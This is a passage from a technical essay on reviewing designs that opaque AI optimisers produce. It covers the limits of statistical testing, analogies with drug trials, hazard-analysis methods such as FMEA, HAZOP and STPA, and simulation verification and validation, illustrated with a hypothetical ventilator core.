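In 2026, researchers were arguing about whether to demand explanations at all, though more to improve science than to ensure safety. In *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design*, Lalanne and Miller (2026) consider devices that control light with extremely small structures. They accept that engineers will use opaque optimisers and simulators, but want engineers to make the effort to understand the results too.

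Their most persuasive example is a layer for augmented-reality glasses that must scatter one colour from many directions and let other light through. An optimiser found a pattern that worked for light arriving within 12 degrees of straight on. The researchers then used physical reasoning to find a simple structure, with only two adjustable values, that worked up to 45 degrees. This structure scored worse on the optimiser's objective because it scattered too much background light. The researchers analysed the cause and realised that an anti-reflection coating would help. The coated version beat the optimiser's design in every respect. This is a single comparison, and Miller was one of the designers. In the gravitational-wave detector work, by contrast, the optimiser found layouts that experienced physicists had missed.

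Lalanne and Miller also describe an explanation that was true but not very informative. Researchers had moved two holes in a tiny light trap, which raised its quality factor (a measure of how well it holds light) tenfold. They attributed this to a gentler boundary, which reduces the components of the light that leak out. But every good trap has fewer of these components, so the explanation largely restates that the trap holds light well. A later analysis found that light travelled through the improved trap at about half the speed and matched the mirrors at its ends better. Engineers could apply both findings to other devices.

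Reviewers need to recognise uninformative explanations, especially if they ask a language model to explain another system's design. The explanation "the branches improve mixing" would sound reasonable for almost any ventilator core. A reviewer can test it by asking how much heat recovery will fall if a particular branch is blocked, and then blocking that branch. Krenn and colleagues ran this kind of test when they simulated infinitely heavy mirrors.

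*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) presents the case for accepting whatever performs well. Methods that rely on large amounts of data and computation have often beaten methods built on human theory. A model can also be useful when its picture of the world is wrong. Ancient theories of optics, for example, were wrong but described refraction quite accurately. Some AI discoveries may even depend on mathematics that people cannot follow, in which case insisting on human understanding could slow progress. Shalyt and colleagues raise this last possibility as a caveat to their own view that AI should explain more. They argue that it is harder for people to supervise or verify unexplained models, or to learn where they stop working.

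The harm caused by delay is a stronger argument against waiting for an explanation in medicine than in theoretical physics. If a better stent would prevent 200 deaths a year, holding it back for six months to explain it would mean 100 preventable deaths. Understanding can also come after use. In 2016, AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go, made a move so strange that some players suspected an operator's mistake. Dharna and colleagues recount that Go players have since absorbed the idea. But learning through use is more dangerous with a ventilator core than in Go, because people might fall ill before anyone understands what the core does.

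Reviewers can require engineers to understand some aspects of a design and not others, though both sides treat understanding as all or nothing. They could approve a ventilator core without knowing why it transfers heat so well, provided they know where the water goes. A flight-control part requires more understanding, because no test programme could come close to confirming directly that it meets a one-in-a-billion failure limit. Engineers have to rely on a calculation instead, and for that they need to know how the parts fail and whether they fail independently.

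## Approving a design on test results alone

Suppose nobody can work out where the water goes in the tangled ventilator core, and the manufacturer offers test results instead of an explanation. Reviewers can learn a lot by running many copies of the core and counting how often something goes wrong. The count is as valid for a core that nobody understands as for a stack of flat plates. It sets an upper limit on how often the event they counted happens under the conditions they tested. How low that limit is depends mainly on the number of tests.

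### How much a clean record proves

When a design passes every test, the limit follows from the *rule of three*. Let p be the probability that a single test ends in failure, and suppose that the tests are independent. The probability of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The next step is to find the failure rate at which such a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

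For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be below 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications after keyhole operations. After 60 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 5% (3/60).

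To show that a product harms fewer than 1 user in 10,000, a manufacturer must test it on 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 users and find that none are harmed. If one is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of users tested, and the manufacturer needs 47,000. For the ventilator, each test requires a household to live with the core for as long as the illness would take to develop. Even if no one fell ill in 30,000 households, the core could still harm ten households among 100,000 customers.

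To show that a design meets the aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Testing day and night would take about 342,000 years with one copy, or 342 years with a thousand.

The rule can be too pessimistic when reviewers add several bounds. If none of 3,000 users suffers any of ten kinds of injury, the bound for each kind is 0.1%, and the ten bounds add up to 1%. But applying the rule to all ten kinds combined gives a bound of only 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for compounding pessimism in this way.

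It can also be too optimistic, because 30,000 tests on cores from one production batch in one laboratory are not really independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed what assessors could conclude about software.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

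Two papers from 1993 concluded that engineers could not avoid these testing requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

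Fixing faults as they appear has limited benefit, because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to extrapolate how the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs. One program would have reached the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

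Backup programs, like backup parts, help much less if they do not fail independently, and testing cannot establish that their failures are independent. Suppose two programs would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested them for a hundred years would most likely see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of a thousand. In a well-known experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

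Littlewood and Strigini put the limits of testing in terms of what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion hours without failure. Engineers might build a system that reliable, but they would not know that they had done so until it had been in use for a very long time.

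Both papers are about software. Ordinary structures are easier to test because they respond to stress predictably. A beam that holds 150 tonnes will hold 100, so one overload test covers all the lighter loads. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, which no overload test covers. Littlewood and Strigini expect the same problem in any sufficiently complex design, including one built entirely in hardware. An optimised bracket probably behaves like a beam, but Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on cells with no visible connection to its output, seems closer to software. Engineers who cannot explain a design may not know which it resembles, and so cannot tell how much an overload test proves.

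Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment and how it recognises a wrong answer mattered more in longer tests.

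### Accelerated tests, prior evidence and large fleets

Engineers can sometimes shorten a test by running it faster than real use. A heart beats about 37 million times a year, so a machine that flexes a stent 50 times a second could reproduce ten years of heartbeats in about three months. Butler and Finelli accept this principle. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. But flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time between inputs to skip.

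Accelerated testing also requires a theory of what wears the design out. Faster flexing reproduces metal fatigue but not ten years of corrosion in blood. Hotter air might speed up corrosion in a ventilator but also kill the mould that would have made people ill. A manufacturer that cannot explain how its core works has little basis for choosing which stress to increase.

Another reply is that any sensible company already has some beliefs about a design before testing it. Bayesian methods combine what assessors believed before a test with its results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, and to use all available information even when no failures have occurred.

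Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much this could reduce the testing needed for self-driving cars. In 2013, the American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car is at least as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death, the figure in a widely cited RAND Corporation study. Zhao and colleagues supposed that the company was already 90% sure that its car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. For the other 10%, they made the most pessimistic assumption, that the car is only just worse than human drivers and therefore hard to tell apart from an acceptable one.

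The calculation is easiest in odds. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95% means 19 to 1, so the road test has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. Each mile without a death favours the safer possibility slightly, and n such miles multiply the odds by about

e^(n × (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)).

The test improves the odds by a factor of 2.1 after 69 million miles. If the company was only 10% sure at the start, the test has to improve the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

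Prior evidence can therefore cut the testing to a quarter or nearly double it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. That is mechanism evidence, so a design that nobody understands benefits less from this method than an ordinary one. A good track record is a weak substitute. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, ten successes in ten projects with the same development method give a 92% chance that the next will succeed, provided it resembles the others.

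The remaining reply is to test with large fleets, which have provided more evidence than sceptics expected. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer of self-driving cars had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that Susan Paddock, a statistician on the RAND study, thought even 10 million would be too few to draw conclusions about safety. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over roughly that distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had. This is enough data to compare crash rates directly, without the rule of three.

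But even this fleet is too small to measure the rarest events. At an average of 25 miles an hour, its 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours of driving, less than half a percent of the 3 billion hours that the aircraft limit would require. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating the safety of machine-learning components, still considers it impractical to show that catastrophes are rare by mileage alone. Collecting evidence from a fleet also exposes the public to risk, so that evidence cannot justify releasing the first thousand cars.

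### Why medicines can do without an explanation

Regulators routinely approve medicines on evidence of their effects. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still disagree about how it works. Three practices provide much of the assurance that an explanation would otherwise provide.

*Dose escalation* limits the harm from unexpected effects. After animal tests, researchers give a few volunteers a small fraction of the expected dose, watch them closely, and raise the dose only if nothing serious happens. This works because many harms grow with the dose and have some early warning signs.

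In a *controlled trial*, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. They need the comparison because many harms also occur without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack in a year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. With 3,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect about 33 heart attacks in the drug group and 30 in the other, a difference too small to notice. Yet the drug would cause 1,000 extra heart attacks a year among a million users. Researchers would need about 163,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The rule of three overstates what a trial can detect here, because it assumes that a single case would reveal the hazard.

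The *indication* is the use for which regulators approve a drug, usually a particular disease in a particular group of patients. A narrow indication keeps the drug's use close to what researchers tested. It also limits the risk to people who stand to benefit, which is why a hazard unacceptable in a ventilator may be tolerable in a cancer drug.

These practices can miss rare reactions. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, notes that a reaction unseen in 1,000 trial participants could still affect up to 0.3% of later users. Regulators accept this partly because they can keep collecting reports after approval.

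Most of the safeguards in drug trials have no equivalent for a bridge. Engineers can load a bridge gradually with lorries, which resembles dose escalation, but this reveals little about corrosion in its thirtieth year. A bridge is usually one of a kind, so the sample size is one and the rule of three can't usefully limit the estimated failure rate. A hundred thousand safe crossings are still tests of a single bridge, and one collapse can kill everyone on it. There is also no comparison group. Patients can refuse a drug or stop taking it if they get a rash, but people living near a factory never agreed to a trial and can't easily move away.

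The ventilator is an intermediate case. Its manufacturer could install new and conventional cores at random in several thousand willing households and ask everyone about coughs, sleep and headaches. That would cost far more than a laboratory test, but the expense seems reasonable when nobody understands the new core and it will be used in bedrooms.

### Harms nobody measured and conditions nobody tested

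More tests reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they do not reveal a harm that the testers do not record. A laboratory could measure a ventilator's heat recovery, fan power and leakage in 30,000 trials, and it would still not have tested for mould if it never sampled the air for spores. Participants in a drug trial can report a symptom that no researcher thought to ask about, but a bench test of a ventilator has no occupants to report a smell or trouble breathing.

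Recording too little detail is a milder form of the same problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can intervene when a self-driving car plans a dangerous move. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that contains only "four failures" does not distinguish needless braking from a possible collision. They show that assessors who make cautious assumptions to allow for the missing detail can still be dangerously optimistic.

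Test results are also limited because test conditions may differ from those in use. A core that stays dry through 30,000 trials in a Norwegian winter may hold water in Singapore. Counting machine-days can also hide how long each core ran. Running 30,000 cores for one day each gives the same total as running 30 cores for 1,000 days, but only the second test leaves time for mould to grow.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing is needed when conditions change. Suppose the car from their first example has driven its 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to operate in another. If assessors are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further testing. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. A small doubt about whether the old evidence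 still applies can require more testing than the original claim did. That doubt is hard to remove for an unexplained design, because nobody knows which differences between the two places matter.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The hazards that explanations and tests reveal overlap only in part:

| Hazard | Mechanism evidence | Behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A common side effect, such as a hum at night | Easy to miss, because it plays no part in the main function | A few trials reveal it if somebody listens |
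| A rare combination of part failures | A fault tree can reveal it if engineers know how the parts interact | May take billions of hours to appear |
| A slow harm, such as mould in the third year | Tracing the water reveals it | Short tests miss it |
| A physical effect missing from the theory, as in Thompson's chip | Invisible | Shows up if it changes something the testers measure |
| A harm that nobody has thought of | Invisible | Shows up only if people are exposed and can report it |

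An explanation can cover conditions and failure rates that no laboratory can test, but only as far as its theory is right. Test results do not depend on the theory, but they hold only for what the testers tried and recorded, so the FAA usually wants both for complex aircraft structures. Each kind of evidence also improves the other. An engineer who knows where water collects can tell the laboratory where to put the moisture sensor, and an unexpected puddle on the test bench can reveal that the explanation is wrong.

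The benefit of using both explanations and tests depends on how often they miss the same hazardous designs. Suppose 20 of the submitted designs are hazardous, and reviewers who rely on explanations catch 12. If tests catch half of hazardous designs, regardless of whether reviewers caught them, they will catch 4 of the remaining 8, and the combined catch rate will be 80%. But some of those 8 got through because nobody thought of the harm in question, and the people who planned the tests probably didn't think of it either. If tests catch only 1 of the 8, then 7 hazardous designs go on sale and the catch rate is 65%.

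## Finding hazards when the workings cannot be traced

An engineer will trace the water in a ventilator, or put a moisture sensor in it, only if somebody has already thought of water as a danger. To rely less on luck, reviewers carry out a *hazard analysis*, a systematic procedure for listing the ways a design could harm people. Most of the standard techniques come from industries where designers could explain every part of a machine. Some can hardly be applied to the tangled core, but others require very little knowledge of its inside.

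### Techniques that start from the parts

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works upwards from components. As Abdulkhaleq and Wagner explain in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), analysts set the scope, list the ways each part could fail, and work out the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number*. On a scale of 1 to 10, a drain blocked by dust might score 6, 5 and 7, giving a risk priority number of 210. A rattling cover might score 2, 6 and 1, giving 12, so the engineers would deal with the drain first.

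A part fails when it stops doing its job, so analysts have to know what each part is for. Nobody can say what any one passage in the tangled core is for. Analysts could treat the whole core as one part that can leak, clog or crack, but they would then have three entries instead of hundreds. Neither version would include the damp pocket, because a core with a damp pocket has not failed.

Fault trees run the other way, from an unwanted event down to its causes. If the event is "mould spores in the bedroom air", biology can supply the first branches. Mould grows in the core only if spores get in, there is dust to feed on, the temperature is suitable and the core stays damp. Preventing any one of these conditions would stop it. Household filters let some spores and dust through, and the temperature has to suit people, so dampness is the only condition left to prevent. The tree ends there because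 analysts don't know which passages hold water or why.

Chemical plants mostly use the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). In the procedure in the University of Idaho's *HAZOP*, a team starts with one component and its design intention, which is what it is supposed to do. The team combines a quantity such as flow with a *guide word* such as "reverse" to form a deviation, reverse flow, and looks for causes and consequences. The consultancy Primatech explains two less obvious guide words. "As well as" means everything intended happens together with something else, and "other than" means something quite different happens instead. Primatech warns against taking deviations from a standard list by rote, because the guide words are there to make people think.

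HAZOP covers more than broken parts, but the team can only identify a deviation if it knows what the design is supposed to do. Water is supposed to run down every plate of a flat-plate core, so "no flow" on one plate is a deviation. In the tangled core, nobody knows which passages water is supposed to reach, so the team can't tell whether a dry passage is a deviation. The team can still apply the guide words at the air openings and the drain, because everyone knows what those are for.

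### Techniques that start from functions or losses

In a *functional hazard assessment*, analysts list what the whole product does for its users, consider how each function could go wrong, and grade the consequences. Aircraft manufacturers use this method to list and grade failure conditions. A ventilator, for example, supplies fresh air, removes stale air and recovers heat. Analysts can work out what happens if the fresh air stops, even without looking inside the ventilator. But they will overlook mould unless someone has described the function as supplying air that is fit to breathe. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) finds that functional hazard assessment and FMEA can both rank risks by severity and likelihood, but that neither shows how failures combine or how a fault spreads.

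Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) because many accidents happen when every component works as intended. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) treats safety as a problem of control and divides the technique into four steps. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the product and what information each controller receives. Next they look for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally work out how each one could happen.

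*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook's four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The action may be missing when needed, be present when it does harm, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. In the ventilator, the electronics might stop the fan at midnight while the core is still wet if their only humidity sensor were in the outlet duct, where the air had already dried. Analysts can find this flaw, and propose running the fan for longer, without knowing the shape of a single channel, provided they suspect that the core can be wet.

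Wang and Wagner (2018) recommend STPA to software teams because FMEA and fault trees need a detailed, stable architecture, which early-stage projects don't yet have. Reviewers of a superhuman design have a finished architecture but can't read it, so they have much the same difficulty using those methods. STPA is less useful for a passive object such as a bracket, whose only controllers are the people who make, install and inspect it.

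| Technique | Starting point | What analysts must know about the inside | Use on the tangled core |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts | What each part does and how it can fail | Only with the core as a single part |
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | Which internal failures cause it | Ends after a level or two |
| HAZOP | The intention of each component | What should happen in each component | Works at the openings |
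| Functional hazard assessment | What the product does for users | Almost nothing | Works, but only for the functions listed |
| STPA | Losses | Who or what controls the product, and what they can sense | Works, but some causes stay unexplained |

### Working inwards from the outside

Reviewers can combine the usable parts of these techniques into a procedure that treats the product as a closed box. They first list everything that crosses the product's boundary in either direction, intended or not. For the ventilator, this means air, water, heat, sound, vibration, electricity, particles and waste. They then list everyone who encounters the product between manufacture and disposal, including factory workers, installers, occupants, whoever changes the filters, neighbours and recyclers. Next, they apply guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "earlier", "later" and "other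 than" to each crossing and each group.

Eight crossings, six groups and seven guide words make 336 questions. At two minutes each, a team would need about 11 hours, which is cheap compared with testing cores in thousands of homes. Most answers will be trivial, but a few will not be:

| Crossing and guide word | What could happen | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Air, as well as | Fresh air brings spores or fumes from new plastic with it | Occupants, especially babies and people with asthma |
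| Sound, other than | The branches whistle instead of giving a steady rush | Anyone trying to sleep |
| Water, less | Less water leaves by the drain than the air deposits | Occupants, if mould grows in what remains |
| Water, later | Dirty water pours out when someone tilts the core | The person servicing it |
| Particles, later | Old walls turn brittle and release dust when crushed | Recyclers |

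Even a basic list of crossings can prevent surprising omissions. Caseley, Guerra and Froom (2006) compared the hazards that two contractors had identified for military equipment. One contractor listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other did the reverse. A list of crossings would include both vibration and air before anyone had studied the equipment.

The list is also short, because only matter, energy and signals can cross a boundary, so it is easier to complete than a list of everything that could go wrong inside. But matter and energy can also stay inside. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) reports that its HAZOP tended to overlook pockets, low points in pipes, and pipes themselves as places where liquid could collect. Reviewers should therefore compare what enters with what leaves, and ask where any difference has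 gone.

### The water in the ventilator

Suppose instruments at the openings show that the fresh air loses 360 grams of water an hour inside the tangled core, while only 330 grams an hour come out of the drain. The other 30 grams an hour must be staying inside, so after an eight-hour night the core will hold 240 grams, about a cupful. The reviewers don't know exactly where this water is, but they know that it is on the fresh-air side, that ordinary dust will reach it, and that the fan blows air from there into the bedrooms. Mould usually needs only a day or two of damp to start growing.

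The finding leads to a simple laboratory test. Technicians weigh a dry core, then run it for eight hours with outdoor air at 32°C and 80% relative humidity and indoor air at 24°C. They switch it off, let it drain for an hour and weigh it again. They should repeat the test with the core tilted a few degrees, because installers do not always hang boxes level, and with a year's worth of dust inside.

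Weighing a core can detect water but not mould. To check for mould, the laboratory could run several cores for six months, with humid days and idle nights, and count the spores in the air entering and leaving. If the air leaving regularly contains more spores than the air entering, something in the core is probably producing them.

Reviewers can now write a design requirement that the core hold no more than 5 grams of water one hour after the humid run and return to its dry weight, give or take a gram, within 24 hours. These limits are invented, and a real manufacturer would need help from someone who studies indoor mould to set them. The manufacturer can also give the requirement to the design system as a penalty for each gram of water retained. The system would then avoid standing water even though it had no information about lungs.

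An optimiser could satisfy this requirement with a core that holds 4.9 grams in one warm, dusty corner. That core would pass the weighing test and still grow mould, so the spore test remains necessary. It is best to keep the spore test's results out of the optimiser's score.

### How much hazard analysis finds

In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and note that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee a complete list of hazards. Measuring how many hazards these methods miss is difficult because nobody has the true list to compare with, so researchers use substitutes for it.

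The most encouraging figures come from the distillation unit that Taylor and colleagues studied, a plant for recovering methanol at a Danish chemical company. HAZOP and a step-by-step analysis of operators' possible errors together found 99% of the roughly 200 hazards that the team could have identified from diagrams. About 20 more emerged during start-up, lowering the share found to about 90%. That figure assumes that no further hazards existed, but the team wrote its report straight after start-up, so the true share was probably lower.

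The team discovered late that a single fault in the electronic controller could open the valve at the bottom of the vessel and release boiling methanol. They had noticed the general problem earlier but had not fully solved it, and they found the remaining danger through a simple check of the plant's boundary. This is a small piece of evidence for working from the outside.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, worked backwards from 69 incidents, 51 of them at seven Finnish process plants. They judged that four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have revealed 55% of the contributing factors, including 66% of physical factors, 49% of human ones and 33% of those involving management and information. The 55% may be too high because the judges already knew what had happened, or too low because engineers may have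 removed the most easily found hazards before they caused an incident. For an unfamiliar design, 55% seems a more realistic expectation than 90%, since the Danish team was analysing ordinary vessels, pumps and valves.

Direct comparisons tend to favour STPA, though not decisively. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students in three groups analyse the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, changing techniques each time. On average, STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements the students reported, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. These shares add up to 100%, so they rank the techniques but do not show how much all three missed. STPA also took longer: 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Per hour of work, STPA produced about 23% of the requirements and FMEA 21%, which nearly eliminates STPA's lead over FMEA.

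Leveson gives more weight to a 2022 comparison in which experienced teams analysed part of a real fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the automatic shutdown logic that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team, which did not know about the fire, identified its causes with less than half the people and in less than half the time. This result is impressive, but it covers only one plant and one fire, and Leveson developed STPA. Much also depends on how well a team applies the technique. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit, based on a 2025 standard for STPA, that found clear gaps in one project's analysis.

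Two careful teams can also produce very different lists of hazards. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two teams' reviews of a London service for patients who take blood thinners. One team of five used a hospital version of FMEA for six hours and found 72 risks. A matched team spent two hours on structured "what if" questions and found 61. Fewer than half the risks on either list had a match on the other, and the researchers estimated from the overlap that about 190 risks existed. The difference in technique may not explain the mismatch, because in an earlier study that the paper cites, two groups applied FMEA to the same process and agreed on only a few risks.

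Neither London team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, though the service took blood. Both worked from a diagram of the tasks the service controlled, but earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients moved between services. An outside-in analysis can miss hazards in the same way if reviewers consider only the ventilator and leave out the ducts, the installer's ladder or the neighbour's window.

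The evidence therefore favours using several techniques and several teams. For the Airbus A320's high-lift system, the wing surfaces that extend for take-off and landing, Ouattara and Lališ (2026) used STPA to find scenarios and a functional assessment to grade severity. Language models can also draft hazard lists, but in a small manufacturing trial by Fraunhofer IKS their lists were less complete than those experts produced alone. A ready-made list may also narrow the range of hazards reviewers consider.

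Reviewers can find most hazards and still miss at least one in most designs. If a ventilator has ten hazards and reviewers have a 90% chance of finding each, independently, the chance that they find all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. They would almost certainly find some and send the design back for changes, but they might then approve the revised design with a missed hazard still in it.

### When the outside view is not enough

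The outside-in procedure requires little knowledge of a design's inside, but relying on it alone is risky because it requires a lot of knowledge about people and substances. In 1975, an engineer who made a complete list of a large cooling system's crossings would have included fine water droplets, but would probably have wrongly dismissed them as harmless. In 1976, an outbreak of pneumonia among guests at a Philadelphia hotel led to the discovery of *Legionella*, a bacterium that grows in warm water and spreads in such droplets.

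Knowledge can also go out of date. In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after replacing the catalyst. According to Leveson, everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactor. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. A reviewer who listed ethylbenzene and the catalyst as inputs would have found an outdated test result showing that the two did not react.

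A dangerous change can also stay hidden inside a machine, as at Moerdijk, where hot spots formed in a reactor that had too few temperature sensors to detect them. In the ventilator, a coating might weaken for five years before it flaked into the air stream, and instruments at the openings would show nothing unusual until then. The guide word "later" prompts reviewers to consider ageing, but does not identify what will age. Comparing what enters with what leaves would not help either, because the coating was in the ventilator from the start.

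Reviewers can partly guard against slow changes in two ways. The manufacturer knows what the core is made of even if nobody can explain its shape, so it can list every material and ask chemists how each one ages in warm, damp air. Technicians can also cut open cores after accelerated ageing, or after a year in volunteers' homes, and look for corrosion, cracks and growth. Both methods involve examining the core itself, but neither requires an explanation of how it transfers heat.

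Reviewing deviations one at a time can also miss hazards that arise only in combination. The ventilator's eight crossings and seven guide words give 56 deviations, which form 1,540 pairs. A clogged filter and a humid night may each be harmless alone but together leave too little airflow to dry the core. Reviewers can find some important pairs by looking for deviations that affect the same quantity, in this case moisture, but they may overlook pairs that interact through a part of the design that nobody understands.

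The procedure is weakest for products whose main danger is that they break. Almost nothing crosses the boundary of an aircraft bracket except force, heat and vibration. Engineers using the procedure quickly reach the obvious conclusion that the bracket might snap and drop what it holds, and they identify who would be underneath. They still need calculations or tests to find out whether it will snap, and under what load.

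## Judging how far a simulation can be trusted

Engineers usually check whether a bracket will snap by simulating it on a computer before they break any real ones. A human-blind design system relies even more on simulations, because it may score a million candidates that nobody ever builds. The manufacturer is then likely to offer reviewers the same simulation as evidence of safety. The FAA trusts computer models of complex structures only after full-scale tests, but reviewers in many other industries have to decide for themselves how far to trust a simulation.

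### Three checks on a simulation

*Verification* means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. *Validation* means using measurements to check that the equations describe the real world well enough for the intended purpose. *Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how far the result could be from the truth, given what engineers don't know about the inputs and the model.

Take an invented bracket. A program divides it into small elements and calculates the stress in each. The highest stress is 180 megapascals (MPa), then 210 when engineers halve the size of the elements, and 217.5 when they halve it again. Each change is a quarter of the one before, so the changes still to come should add up to

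7.5 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2.5 MPa,

and the result is heading for 220. In a handbook on simulations, NASA (2026) warns that this kind of convergence does not guarantee accuracy. The program may be closing in on the exact solution to the wrong equations.

Suppose the engineers now load a real bracket and measure 240 MPa. The simulation's prediction was 8% too low, and they should judge whether that error is acceptable using a limit they set before the test. NASA also considers it highly risky to validate a model before finishing verification. A programming mistake and a wrong equation might cancel out in one test and then add up in the next.

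The load and the thickness of the metal also vary from one bracket to another. If stress is proportional to the load and inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, and the load and thickness vary independently by 10% and 5%, the stress varies by about √(10² + (2 × 5)²) = 14%. For a metal that yields at 300 MPa, a bracket has about a 1 in 200 chance of yielding if the average stress is 220 MPa, and about a 1 in 26 chance if it is 240 MPa. A simulation that underestimated the stress by 8% would therefore miss most of the risk.

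The *validated range* is the set of conditions under which someone has compared a simulation with measurements and found it accurate enough. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) notes that each output can have its own range. A ventilator simulation might have a wide validated range for heat recovery but none for standing water.

### How much evidence a decision needs

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging simulations of medical devices. It ties the evidence a simulation needs to the decision that depends on it. The US Food and Drug Administration extended this approach in guidance for manufacturers, the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The main steps, applied to a stent like the magnesium one that GPT-6 Astra redesigned, might look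 like this:

| Step | What the manufacturer works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | A precise question about the real device | Will the stent resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load? |
| Context of use | What the simulation will calculate, and what other evidence will help to answer the question | Simulated strains, combined with fatigue tests on real stents, give a safety factor |
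| Model risk | How much the simulation influences the decision, and what a wrong decision would do | Medium influence, because tests also count; serious consequences, because a fracture could kill |
| Evidence | Which checks to run, and how rigorous each must be | Measure strain in many stents instead of one |
| Applicability | Whether the evidence carries over to the new case | Did the measured stents have the same metal and similar bends? |

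In an FDA webinar of the same title (2024), an agency scientist explained that "Is the stent safe?" would be too broad a question. The simulation's influence depends on what other evidence the manufacturer offers. If the manufacturer dropped the fatigue tests and relied on the simulation alone, its influence would rise to high, and the simulation would need stronger evidence to support it.

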